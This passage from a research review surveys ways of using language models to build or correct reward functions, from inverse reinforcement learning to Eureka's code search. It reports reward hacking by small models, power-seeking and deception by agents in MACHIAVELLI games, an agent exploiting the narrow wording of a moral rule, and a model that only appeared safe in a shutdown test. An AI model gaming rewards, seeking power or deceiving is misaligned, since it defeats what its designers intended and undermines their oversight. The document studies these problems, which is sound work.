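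Instructions can also be vague. If the person says only "Stay away", a second language model, GPT-5, receives the demonstration and the shortest path between its start and end points. If the demonstrated path bends away from the table, the model can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the table". When several completions fit, it returns all of them, and each becomes an extra training example.

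### How well the masks worked

Hwang and colleagues simulated people who liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, such as the distance to the laptop or the tilt of the mug, giving 242 possible preferences. They trained the reward model on 40 of these, fine-tuned it on 30 others, and counted how often it picked the better of two new paths. Masked IRL matched or outperformed, by up to 15 per cent, a network that received the instruction but no mask. That network needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. Deleting the masked numbers worked when the researchers supplied perfect masks, but did poorly with masks from the language model. As in the image task, the language model's knowledge helped most when other evidence could be used to correct it.

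Vague instructions mostly led the language model to mark too many numbers as relevant. Only 53 per cent of the numbers it marked were relevant, compared with 71 per cent after clarification and 79 per cent for instructions that were clear from the start. The clarified instructions included the right meaning 76 per cent of the time. The test covered only six preferences, each about a single object, and the researchers trained the reward model on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so the method would probably do a little worse in ordinary use.

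Two experts guided a real robot arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers then had each reward model choose among recorded paths for preferences it had not seen in training. Masked IRL's choices fell short of the best available path by 45 per cent less than the unmasked network's, or 59 per cent less with perfect masks. Choosing from recorded paths is an easier test than training a policy, because a policy in training can find strange behaviour that no demonstrator would produce.

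### Choosing what to ask

A robot that is still unsure can ask for more evidence. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* selects the starting point of the next demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the reward, or improve the robot's policy, as much as possible. In the rug example, that could be a starting point with an open path across the rug and only a short detour around it.

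A language model can ask people clarifying questions in words. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to ask better questions. The model proposes several questions, a simulated user answers each one, and the reward is the difference between log-probabilities with and without the clarification. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also uses a form of information gain to teach language models to clarify.

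A question can yield information without being useful. If rewards A and B are equally likely, asking which is right gains one bit of information and is worth 1 point to the robot, because the answer may change its path. Asking whether the person likes the colour of the rug could also gain one bit, but it would be worth nothing if the colour doesn't affect the route. REVOIR avoids this problem by scoring each question on how much the answer is expected to improve the result. A method that rewards information alone needs some other way to keep its questions relevant to the task.

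### A reward inside the language model

All these methods use the language model to help interpret somebody's behaviour. A bolder claim is that the model already contains a reward function, because learning to predict human text is itself a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) reformulates one IRL algorithm as an extension of next-word prediction and extracts rewards from the result. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and derives a reward, called the endogenous reward, from any model trained on next-word prediction, with no extra training.

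As before, the text so far is the state s, and the next token, a word or part of a word, is the action a. For every possible token, the language model computes a number called a logit, f(s, a), and turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(f(s, a)) / Σ exp(f(s, a′))

A language model turns its logits into token probabilities using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a noisily rational writer would choose tokens by the same formula, with the expected future return Q(s, a) in place of the logit. One standard IRL method looks for the Q that makes the recorded actions most probable, and next-word training looks for the logits that make the recorded words most probable. These are the same problem, so the logits are a solution for Q.

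To get from Q to a reward, define the soft value of a state as V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). It is close to the largest Q available in that state, and somewhat higher when several options are good. The soft Bellman equation states that the return from an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

Solving for the reward gives r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′). Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the same reward is also

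r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Suppose a model gives a two-token answer to a question about where to walk. The first token is "around", with a logit of 2, or "over", with a logit of 0. The second is "rugs" or "toys", with logits of 1 and 0 after "around" and of 3 and 0 after "over". The soft value is log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31 after "around", log(e³ + e⁰) = 3.05 after "over", and zero after the last token.

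| Answer | Reward for the first token | Reward for the second token | Total reward | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| around rugs | 2 − 1.31 = 0.69 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1.69 | 0.64 |
| over rugs | 0 − 3.05 = −3.05 | 3 − 0 = 3 | −0.05 | 0.11 |

When we add up the rewards in an answer, the values in the middle cancel, leaving the log-probability of the whole answer plus V at the start. V at the start is the same for every answer to a given question, so the endogenous reward ranks those answers by how likely the model is to write them. "Around rugs" scores 1.74 higher than "over rugs" because it is 5.7 times as likely.

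The rewards for single tokens are less meaningful than the totals. Adding 10 to both logits after "over" would leave every prediction unchanged, so next-word training does not determine their overall level. But the addition would lower the reward for "over" by 10 and raise the reward for the following token by 10. This is reward shaping with a potential derived from V. Li, Xu and colleagues point out that the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the log-probability alone.

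### What the derivation assumes

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that writers are noisily rational in pursuing the true reward. Behaviour alone can't provide this assumption about the planner. Web text also contains mistakes, advertisements and arguments between people who want different things. Li, Xu and colleagues note that a response frequent in the training data becomes more probable and so gets a higher reward. A popular misconception can therefore outscore a rarer correct statement. They also warn that training on this reward could amplify a model's existing biases.

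Its guarantees depend on ε, the largest difference in log-probability between the language model and the ideal writer for any token in any context. If an answer has H tokens, the error in the predicted preference between two answers is at most H · ε / 2. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, this limit is below 1, the largest error possible, only if ε is below 0.002. Another theorem limits how far a policy falls short of the ideal writer. That limit grows with H² for plain imitation but only with H after reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. Both are upper limits, so the smaller one doesn't prove that the policy trained with reinforcement learning is better. The theory also implies that repeating the process with the improved model brings no further gain.

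The experiments gave mixed support. On RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers, the endogenous reward of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 70.2 per cent of the time. The best specially trained reward model in the comparison scored 70.1, and the best other method that needed no training scored 64.6. The endogenous reward did well on chat and safety, but scored only 57 per cent on mathematics, 53 on code and 49 on the hardest pairs, where guessing would score 50. The Qwen model had also already been tuned to follow instructions, so the result does not show what ordinary human text contains by itself.

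The prompt changed the model's reward considerably. The model chose correctly on 77 per cent of academic pairs when the prompt described academic preferences, but on only 32 per cent of the same pairs when the prompt was about literature and art. A single model can therefore produce many different rewards, so people still have to describe the one they want.

### When the likeliest text is not the best

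Training a model on its own log-probabilities mostly raises the probability of answers it already favoured. Under KL-regularised optimisation, with a reward of log π₀(x), the best new policy is proportional to π₀(x) to the power 1 + β. In the example, the model chooses "around" over "over" with probability 0.88. If those were complete answers, training with β = 1 would raise this to 0.98. The ranking of answers by probability never changes. This can help where the most likely answer tends to be right, which may explain how Li, Xu and colleagues raised a mathematics model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8.

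Log-probabilities are also biased towards short answers. They are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, fine-tuned four language models on 100,000 example answers and then trained them further on their own log-probabilities. The new models lost to the fine-tuned ones they started from in 11 of 12 head-to-head comparisons, which covered three sets of prompts and used GPT-4o as the judge.

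The remedy was to subtract the log-probability that the same model gave each token halfway through fine-tuning. The reward then measures what the second half of the examples taught the model. With this change, the new models won 55 to 67 per cent of the comparisons on every set. In one illustration, an answer about overtime pay multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the wrong digit got a low reward. Adding the V terms back made the results worse for all four models, which is consistent with the fact that next-word training does not determine the overall level of the logits.

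In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found another problem in creative writing, which they call triviality bias. If the reward for a token is its log-probability under a fixed model, and nothing else constrains the policy, the policy maximizes its expected reward by always choosing the most likely token. For example, if "around" has a log-probability of −0.13 and the alternative has −2.13, a policy that writes "around" with probability p has an expected reward of −0.13p − 2.13(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. In stories and essays, the most likely words often form stock phrases, so the writing becomes more uniform.

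Their correction compares two versions of a model: a generalist, π_b, and a specialist, π_s, which is the same model after fine-tuning on good writing. The reward for a token is

log π_s + k · (1 − π_s)^λ · log(π_s / π_b)

The last factor is positive for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. The middle factor shrinks the correction for tokens that the specialist was almost certain to write, and k and λ set the correction's strength and shape. For example, k and λ could both be 1, and fine-tuning could raise the probability of a vivid word from 5 to 20 per cent and, in another place, that of a stock word from 90 to 95 per cent. The stock word would then score 1.56 higher than the vivid one without the correction and 0.45 higher with it.

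Wang and colleagues averaged rewards over the length of a text, which removes the advantage of short answers. With this change, even the uncorrected reward improved a fine-tuned Qwen model on eight of nine writing scores, and the corrected reward did better on all nine. The score for literature and the arts was 63.1 after fine-tuning, 64.6 with the uncorrected reward and 67.8 with the corrected one. The researchers also had three language models pick out exceptionally good sentences in 10,000 texts. The uncorrected reward was slightly lower for these sentences than for ordinary ones (−1.11 against −1.08), while the corrected reward was higher (−0.80 against −0.93). However, language models judged all the writing, so these results are more direct evidence of agreement with other models than with readers.

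Both remedies rely on examples that someone has chosen as good. Much of these rewards' usefulness comes from how the examples changed the model, and much less from the original goal of predicting text. But when Wang and colleagues dropped log π_s and used only the correction, the scores fell below those of the fine-tuned model, so the reward still has to include general fluency.

### The same meaning in different words

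A reward based on the probability of exact words may also miss their meaning. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of reward model trained on the same preference comparisons. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much training has raised its probability, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. An explicit reward model applies learned weights to the network's internal representation of the whole answer.

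In a controlled test, the researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both learned the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the wrong paraphrases. The researchers' mathematical analysis suggests that this happens because probabilities add up to one. Making "around" more likely in some context therefore makes other words less likely there, including "past" and "beside", which might express the same advice.

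The difference was smaller with realistic data. After training on a large set of chat comparisons, explicit models chose the better answer 75 per cent of the time on similar data and 67 per cent of the time on paraphrases and translations. Implicit models did so 65 and 60 per cent of the time. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, implicit models did better, choosing the better answer 72 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for explicit models. The researchers tested six models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

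Some researchers had suspected that an implicit reward model is weak because it has to produce answers as well as score them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognised correct routes 99 per cent of the time but could not produce any, so learning to judge did not depend on learning to generate.

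These models learned from preference comparisons, whereas the endogenous reward comes from next-word prediction, so the results do not transfer directly. But the two rewards have a similar form, and the gap between implicit and explicit models remained when the researchers scored answers by the new probability without the old one. A language model can also judge an answer by its probability of writing "Yes" when asked whether the answer is good. Razin and colleagues found that this method behaves much like an explicit reward model. In *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, Liang, Li and colleagues use a model's internal representations to check whether answers are correct, because confidence scores based on token probabilities are "often miscalibrated".

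## Can a model's common sense and moral judgement correct a hand-written reward?

Designers can usually write down the task itself, such as reaching a place or winning a game, but they tend to leave out what everybody knows, for example that most robots should stay dry. A language model could supply the missing part as an extra term in the reward.

*LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a small island grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of simple environments for studying safety problems. A robot gets 50 points for reaching a goal on the island and loses 1 point per step. If it enters the water, it breaks and the attempt ends, but the reward function has no penalty for this. The best policy still avoids the water, because a broken robot never collects the 50 points, but the robot learns this by breaking many times. Leike and colleagues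 wanted the agent to stay out of the water even while learning, so they gave it a sensor that measures its distance from the nearest water.

### A judgement about water

Choi and colleagues turned the sensor reading into words and asked GPT-3 for a verdict. Their prompt introduces a series of judgements about a navigation robot and adds that the robot is not waterproof. It gives three examples: entering a blank square is neutral, entering a square with a pit is bad, and entering a square with money is good. GPT-3 then completes the judgement for a square at a given distance from water, and the reward becomes

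r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + P(good) − P(bad)

where P(good) and P(bad) are the probabilities GPT-3 gives to those words. A square that it calls good with probability 0.7 and bad with probability 0.1 would earn a bonus of 0.6.

| Distance from water | Description in the prompt | Added reward | Total for an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | close to | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | neither close nor far from | 0.6 | −0.4 |
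| 3 | far from | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The researchers trained a standard Q-learning agent for 100,000 steps with and without the added term, using 10 random seeds. Both versions found the optimal policy. During training, the agent without the term entered the water 8,278 times on average, or about once every 12 steps. Adding the term reduced this by 65 per cent to 2,917 times, but the agent still entered the water about once every 34 steps.

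The prompt supplied much of the information needed to correct the reward. It included the sentence "The robot is not waterproof", which states the fact that the reward left out. The sentence comes from Leike and colleagues' description of the island, but a designer who thinks of including it could just as easily subtract a point for entering the water. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) encodes the same hazard by hand as a logical rule, with 100 points for never being in the water, 50 for eventually reaching the goal and −1 for each step. Choi and colleagues also chose distance from water as the only property of a square that the prompt would describe. GPT-3 contributed the inference from "not waterproof" to "water is bad" and the grading by distance. The experiment had no agent with a simple hand-written penalty, so it doesn't show how much GPT-3's grading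 added.

A more recent experiment suggests that a current model could spot the hazard without the hint. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four large language models on the same island, shown as a grid of text characters, with a list of possible moves but no description of the goal, the rewards or the danger. The models chose the moves themselves, and their average scores ranged from 43.7 to 46.0, where the maximum is about 45. However, they may have read about this well-known environment in training, and the experiment did not use their judgement to train another agent.

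Small models trained on the hand-written reward did much worse. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, and those with up to 7 billion learned to head for the water. They seem to have mistaken it for the goal, since entering either ends the attempt. The reward encouraged this mistake, because a robot that breaks in the water after 5 steps loses about 5 points, while one that wanders for 50 steps loses 50. One run with the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but the result was not stable across seeds.

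### When the correction changes the best policy

GPT-3's term is not potential-based, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. It is fairly safe on the island because the penalty for each step is 1 point and the largest bonus is 0.95. An agent that waits far from the water still loses 0.05 points per step, so it scores higher by finishing. If the designer doubled the term, the bonus on squares two or three steps from the water would exceed the step penalty. The agent would then score highest by walking around in the middle of the island and entering the goal just before time ran out.

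Even the original values can change which route is best. Under the corrected reward, the robot loses 13 points for ten steps along the shore, at distance 1, but only 5.6 for a 14-step detour at distance 2. The detour therefore replaces the shore route, which was best under the hand-written reward, and this is probably an improvement for anyone who has to pay for broken robots.

Choi and colleagues point out that a designer worried about such changes can instead use a potential-based term, which could speed up learning but could never make the detour better than the shore. The designer has to choose between this guarantee and the ability to correct a bad reward, because a term that can do that can also override a good reward when the language model judges badly.

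The name *LMPriors* can be misleading here, because the robot's reward term is not a probability that any reward is the right one. If GPT-3 wrongly judged that water was good, the agent would keep receiving the bonus however many robots broke. Another of the paper's experiments, on identifying which of two variables causes the other, comes close to using a prior in the strict sense. It adds GPT-3's log-odds to those of a statistical method, so strong data can outweigh GPT-3's judgement.

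### A conscience for text adventures

Unlike water, much of what people consider wrong can't be detected with a sensor. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used a language model for moral guidance and tested this approach on 25 Infocom text adventures, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. The games' scores often don't account for harm, or even reward it. One scene awards points for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives none for helping an old man. In expert walkthroughs, the researchers labelled 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points as immoral.

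A group of students produced those labels by reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code over six months. They marked every morally relevant event and graded it from 1 to 3, with theft graded 2 and murder 3. The main agents never saw the labels, which were used to measure their behavior.

The agents' guidance came from RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned on everyday moral judgements from the ETHICS dataset. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes ETHICS as more than 130,000 scenarios covering five areas, including commonsense morality. A typical short example is "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat." Longer examples come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the dataset includes only those on which voters largely agreed. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) reports that RoBERTa-large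 judged 90.4 per cent of the ordinary commonsense test cases correctly, but only 63.4 per cent of those selected to be hard.

For each command a that the agent considers, the program puts "I" in front of it, as in "I steal purse.", and the classifier returns a score f(a) for how immoral the sentence is. The agent's estimate of the action's value, given the game text c, then changes to

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 if f(a) > τ, and Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) otherwise

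where τ is a fixed threshold. A penalty of 10 is so large that it effectively bans the action. Hendrycks and colleagues call this policy shaping, because it changes the choice of action directly and leaves the reward alone. They also tried the more usual method of subtracting 0.5 from the reward after each flagged action, and they ran both methods with the students' labels in place of the classifier.

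| Agent | Harm per attempt (sum of grades) | Share of the remaining score earned |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among proposed commands | 2.75 | 0.9% |
| Trained on game score only | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.7% |
| Ban, classifier | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| Reward penalty, students' labels | 1.26 | 3.6% |
| Ban, students' labels | 0.13 | 3.5% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

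The ban reduced harm by 39 per cent on average, and in 22 of the 25 games, while barely lowering scores. But all the trained agents scored less than 4 per cent of the available points, so they had few to lose. The experts' walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral actions and still reach 14.12 on the harm measure, which suggests that finishing the games requires some harm. An agent good enough to finish them would face a harder choice between scoring points and avoiding harm.

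The reward penalty worked less well, perhaps because an action can earn enough points to outweigh a loss of 0.5. But it lets the moral classifier take into account what an action led to, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. Replacing the moral classifier with one that estimates a situation's pleasantness increased overall harm (to 2.44) but reduced the most serious kind (from 0.054 to 0.040 per attempt).

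### The price of better behaviour

Pan and colleagues built a larger test, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in 2023. It consists of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenarios, in which the player picks from a list of actions. Labels record gains in power, damage to other characters' well-being, and ethical violations such as deception and killing. According to the summary in the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained only for reward were best at achieving their goals but behaved worst, and GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between the two.

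*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on ten of the games. It scores violations and power-seeking on scales where an agent that picks at random gets 100.

| Agent | Share of points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on game score only | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
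| Score-trained, half steered by classifiers | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| Fully steered by classifiers | 11.9% | 95 | 88 |
| Language model | 12.8% | 104 | 101 |
| Language model with an ethical instruction | 12.4% | 97 | 99 |

The artificial conscience works like the ban in the Infocom games, with separate scores for immorality, power-seeking and harm to others' well-being. With it, the agent lost 2 of its 29.7 points and committed about nine-tenths fewer violations beyond the number expected from random play. Reducing violations below that number took away many more points. The language-model agents used LLaMA 2, a small model from 2023, and scored barely more than chance, so their moderate number of violations is poor evidence of restraint.

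Mujtaba and colleagues' own method leaves the trained agent as it is and changes its choices afterwards. For each action, it mixes the agent's probability with one derived from a classifier:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

With α = 0.5, the agent lost nearly half its points and committed only slightly fewer violations overall than the one trained with a conscience. The method is better suited to reducing one particular kind of harm without retraining. Steering fully against killing cut it to half the random agent's level, while the conscience left it at 102% of that level. But less killing and physical harm tended to go with more deception and spying, because the alternative in these games is often a milder wrong. Steering toward harm also worked, raising deception and killing in agents trained with a conscience almost to the level of agents trained only on score.

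### Writing the moral theory into the reward

A designer can also skip the classifier and write a moral theory as a formula. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), by Tennant and colleagues, does this for language-model agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. It draws on utilitarianism, in which the morality of an action depends on its consequences, and on deontological ethics, in which it depends on whether the action follows rules.

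In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. An agent rewarded with its own points earns more in any single round by defecting. A utilitarian reward could instead give it the sum of both players' points. With a cooperative partner, it would then get 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. With a partner who defects, it would get 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. A deontological reward could subtract 3 points whenever the agent defects against someone who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise be zero. Both rewards discourage defecting against a cooperative partner. With a partner who always defects, the utilitarian agent keeps cooperating, while the deontological agent has no reason to prefer either action.

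These formulas make the values explicit, so anyone can read them and object. But they work only where someone has already expressed the consequences as numbers, and it isn't obvious that lessons from such a game apply elsewhere. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 study, fine-tuned a language model only on numerical games with moral rewards and no moral language. Harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments fell by up to 35 per cent, but only when the model trained on repeated public goods games, in which players pay into a common fund, and when the difficulty of the environment suited the model's ability. Two-player reciprocity games, the family that includes the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, did not produce the effect.

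*MoralReason* (2025) rewarded the moral reasoning itself, using reinforcement learning to make a language model reason according to a chosen theory, and tested the model on dilemmas unlike those in training. Its score for deontological reasoning rose from about 0.21 to 0.66, and utilitarian training also worked, but virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, remained a problem. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) generated training examples from a utility function with a moral term and fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate them. The resulting agent mostly acted in line with its stated beliefs about the other players, but in some games it did not.

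### From described harm to caused harm

Correcting a reward with a model's moral judgement assumes that a model able to recognise harm in a written description can also recognise harm the agent is about to cause. Results from the Infocom games roughly measure how far this held in 2021. Banning the actions that the students had labelled harmful removed 3.00 of the 3.13 points of harm per attempt, while banning those the classifier judged harmful removed 1.23, about two-fifths as much.

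Some of that gap comes from the classifier's errors on hard cases, but some probably comes from its input. People who write moral stories include the details that matter, such as the expired meat in the ETHICS example. An agent in a game would type something like "feed meat to dog", and nobody could tell from those words alone that anything was wrong. The island robot avoids this problem only because a designer had already decided that distance from water was the important detail.

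Harmful actions are also rare among an agent's possible actions, which makes false alarms a problem. In Mujtaba and colleagues' data, killing and trespassing each have about 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. Their classifiers are about 89 per cent accurate on average and find about 90 per cent of the harmful cases. At those rates, a classifier for killing would flag about 90 real cases and roughly 2,200 harmless ones. Each false alarm discourages the agent from taking an action that may have been right.

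Better models have reduced the recognition problem. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, found that GPT-4 did much better than its predecessors, and concluded that learning to work with common human values is not the hard part of AI ethics. But an agent that recognises a danger can still run into it if it is wrong about its own position. In another of the grid environments, Çağatan and Zhao found that GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava tiles but then walked up into one, because it wrongly concluded that it was level with the gap. Its average score there was −34, where about 40 is possible.

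An agent can also behave safely for the wrong reason. In a test of whether agents let themselves be switched off, the larger Qwen reasoning model got nearly the maximum safety score. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect, so the score alone overstated its understanding.

An agent that understands a moral problem may still not act morally. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language models in repeated games with an explicit moral context and found that they often failed to behave morally, especially when doing so lowered their payoff. This is a reason to put moral judgement in the reward, so that the agent can earn more reward in training by acting morally. The reward still has to cover what the moral rule was meant to prevent. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025),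 a hand-written reward punished an agent only when it directly broke the rule against pushing people off a bridge, and the agent learned to exploit the narrow wording.

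## Can a language model write the reward function as code?

Language models write code well, so a designer can have one write the reward as a program, given a description of the task and the names of the simulator's variables. If the program defines the reward too narrowly, people who read it can spot the gap and close it by editing a line, which they can't do with a neural network. This approach also takes little compute, because the model writes the program once and the simulator then evaluates it at every step. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* notes that in some earlier work a language model scored the agent's behaviour directly, so the agent might need to query it often during training.

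### A reward program for the drawer

A model might write a program like this for the middle drawer:

```python
def reward(hand, handle, opening):
    reach = exp(-10 * distance(hand, handle))
    pull = opening / 0.4
    return 2 * reach + pull
```

Here `hand` and `handle` are positions in metres, and `opening` is how far the drawer has slid out, up to 0.4 metres. The first term approaches 1 as the hand nears the handle, and the second grows as the drawer opens. An arm that holds the handle earns 2 points per step while the drawer is shut and 3 when it is fully open, so the arm earns more by pulling the drawer open.

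Suppose the simulator's `handle` variable stores where the handle was at the start of the attempt. The program still runs and looks just as sensible, but pulling the drawer moves the hand away from the stored position.

| Drawer open by | Reward if `handle` moves with the drawer | Reward if `handle` is the starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 cm | 2.25 | 0.99 |
| 40 cm | 3.00 | 1.04 |

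The arm now gets the most reward by resting its hand on the handle of a closed drawer. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* lists similar errors, such as getting the direction of an axis wrong or treating a local measurement as a global one, and notes that checking whether the code runs won't reveal them. Someone has to notice the problem before making the one-line fix.

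### From preset terms to whole programs

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, left the model less room for such errors by writing the terms of the reward in advance, such as the difference between the height of a robot's body and a target height. GPT-4 first expands the user's instruction into a description of the motion by filling in a template, then turns the description into code that sets the targets and weights. A planner finds suitable actions in real time, so users can watch the result and correct it in words. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stand up and moonwalk after four instructions.

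The system reliably handled 90 per cent of 17 tasks, compared with 50 per cent for a method in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills. Without the motion description, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for opening a drawer but not for bringing the hand to the handle. The numbers in its rewards could also be unreliable. Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, mention that the model set a body height of 0.3 metres for the moonwalk. Its explanation, when prompted, was that the value was arbitrary and needed adjusting to the robot.

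In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the whole program. They gave it a compact description of the environment, a list of useful functions and, in some tests, an example program for a similar task. If the code crashed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again, which reduced the share of faulty programs from 10 per cent to almost none. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, the generated rewards trained policies about as well as expert-written rewards did, or better. Opening a drawer was one of the tasks where they did better. On a door-opening task, however, GPT-4 left the door's movement out of one reward, and the policy learned more slowly.

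Text2Reward also lets a user watch a video of the trained policy and comment on it. For example, the instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down does not specify which way up it should be, and one comment settled this. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent when GPT-4 had started with an example program. Comments helped less when it had started without one. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, looking only at the videos and learning curves, not at the code.

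### Eureka's search

Watching videos takes a person's time in every round. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the process as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a short task description, some general tips on writing rewards, and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and action variables.
2. It writes 16 reward programs independently of one another.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with each program that runs, and a formula specific to the task measures how well each policy succeeds.
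4. Eureka converts the training records of the best program into text. The text lists the value of each term in the reward, and the success score, at regular points during training.
5. GPT-4 receives this text with the best program and writes 16 new versions.

Each search has five rounds of 16 programs, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so they trained up to 400 policies per task. Many programs crash, but this is a minor problem because the model writes 16 at a time. Zeng and colleagues cite 9 working programs out of 16 for the original version of GPT-4. If each program independently works with that probability, all 16 fail in only about two rounds per million.

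The written feedback helps GPT-4 find out why a reward failed. For the faulty drawer program, it would show `reach` near its maximum and `pull` staying at zero. Eureka's prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or removing a term whose value hardly changes, and rescaling terms that are much larger than the others. If GPT-4 reduced the weight of `reach` from 2 to 0.5, the arm would earn 1.01 points per step for holding the drawer fully open and 0.5 for holding it shut. The reward would still dip as the drawer began to move, but the best policy would now be to open it. The search could therefore fix the behaviour without anyone discovering that `handle` was the wrong variable. When Ma and colleagues withheld the values of the separate terms and gave GPT-4 only the success scores, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

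The full test covered 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. The tasks ranged from balancing a pole to throwing objects from one robot hand to another. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the expert-written ones on 24 tasks, or 83 per cent. The average improvement was 52 per cent, on a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on the success measure and 1 is the result with the expert's reward. A few scores were extremely high, so Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

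The researchers used learning-algorithm settings that other people had tuned to suit the expert rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage in the comparison. However, Eureka could pick the best of hundreds of programs, while each expert reward was used unchanged. Starting the search from an expert's reward gave better results than either the expert's reward or Eureka alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

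### From the simulator to real robots

A reward that works in a simulator may produce a policy that fails on a real robot. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that a four-legged robot trained with an ordinary Eureka reward could not walk at all outside the simulator. Simulated robots can often score higher by straining their motors, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms. DrEureka's prompt therefore also specifies safe, smooth and stable behaviour.

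DrEureka also uses GPT-4 to decide how much to vary friction, mass and other physical properties during training, so that the policy can handle differences between the simulator and the real world. The system first changes one property at a time and records the range over which an initial policy still works. GPT-4 then chooses narrower ranges within these limits. Without the limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved dangerously or made the robot cut its own power.

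The researchers tested the policies on a 5-metre track, with a target speed of 2 metres per second.

| Reward | Physical variation in training | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 |
| Eureka | None | 0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4, average of 16 policies | 1.66 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4, best of 16 policies | 1.83 |

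With human-designed variation, DrEureka's reward was only slightly better than the human-designed reward (1.35 against 1.32), so most of DrEureka's advantage came from the variation that GPT-4 chose. The average is a fairer figure than the best result because the researchers found the best policy by trying all 16 on the real robot.

In a second test, a robot hand turned a cube as far as it could in 20 seconds. The best DrEureka policy turned it 9.39 radians, about 2.9 times as far as the human-designed policy. DrEureka policies averaged 4.67 radians, but they held the cube for an average of only 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it. The researchers also used DrEureka to train a robot to walk on a yoga ball, a task that had no human design. In the laboratory, the real robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15 seconds, with a loose strap to catch it if it fell.

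### The success measure behind the search

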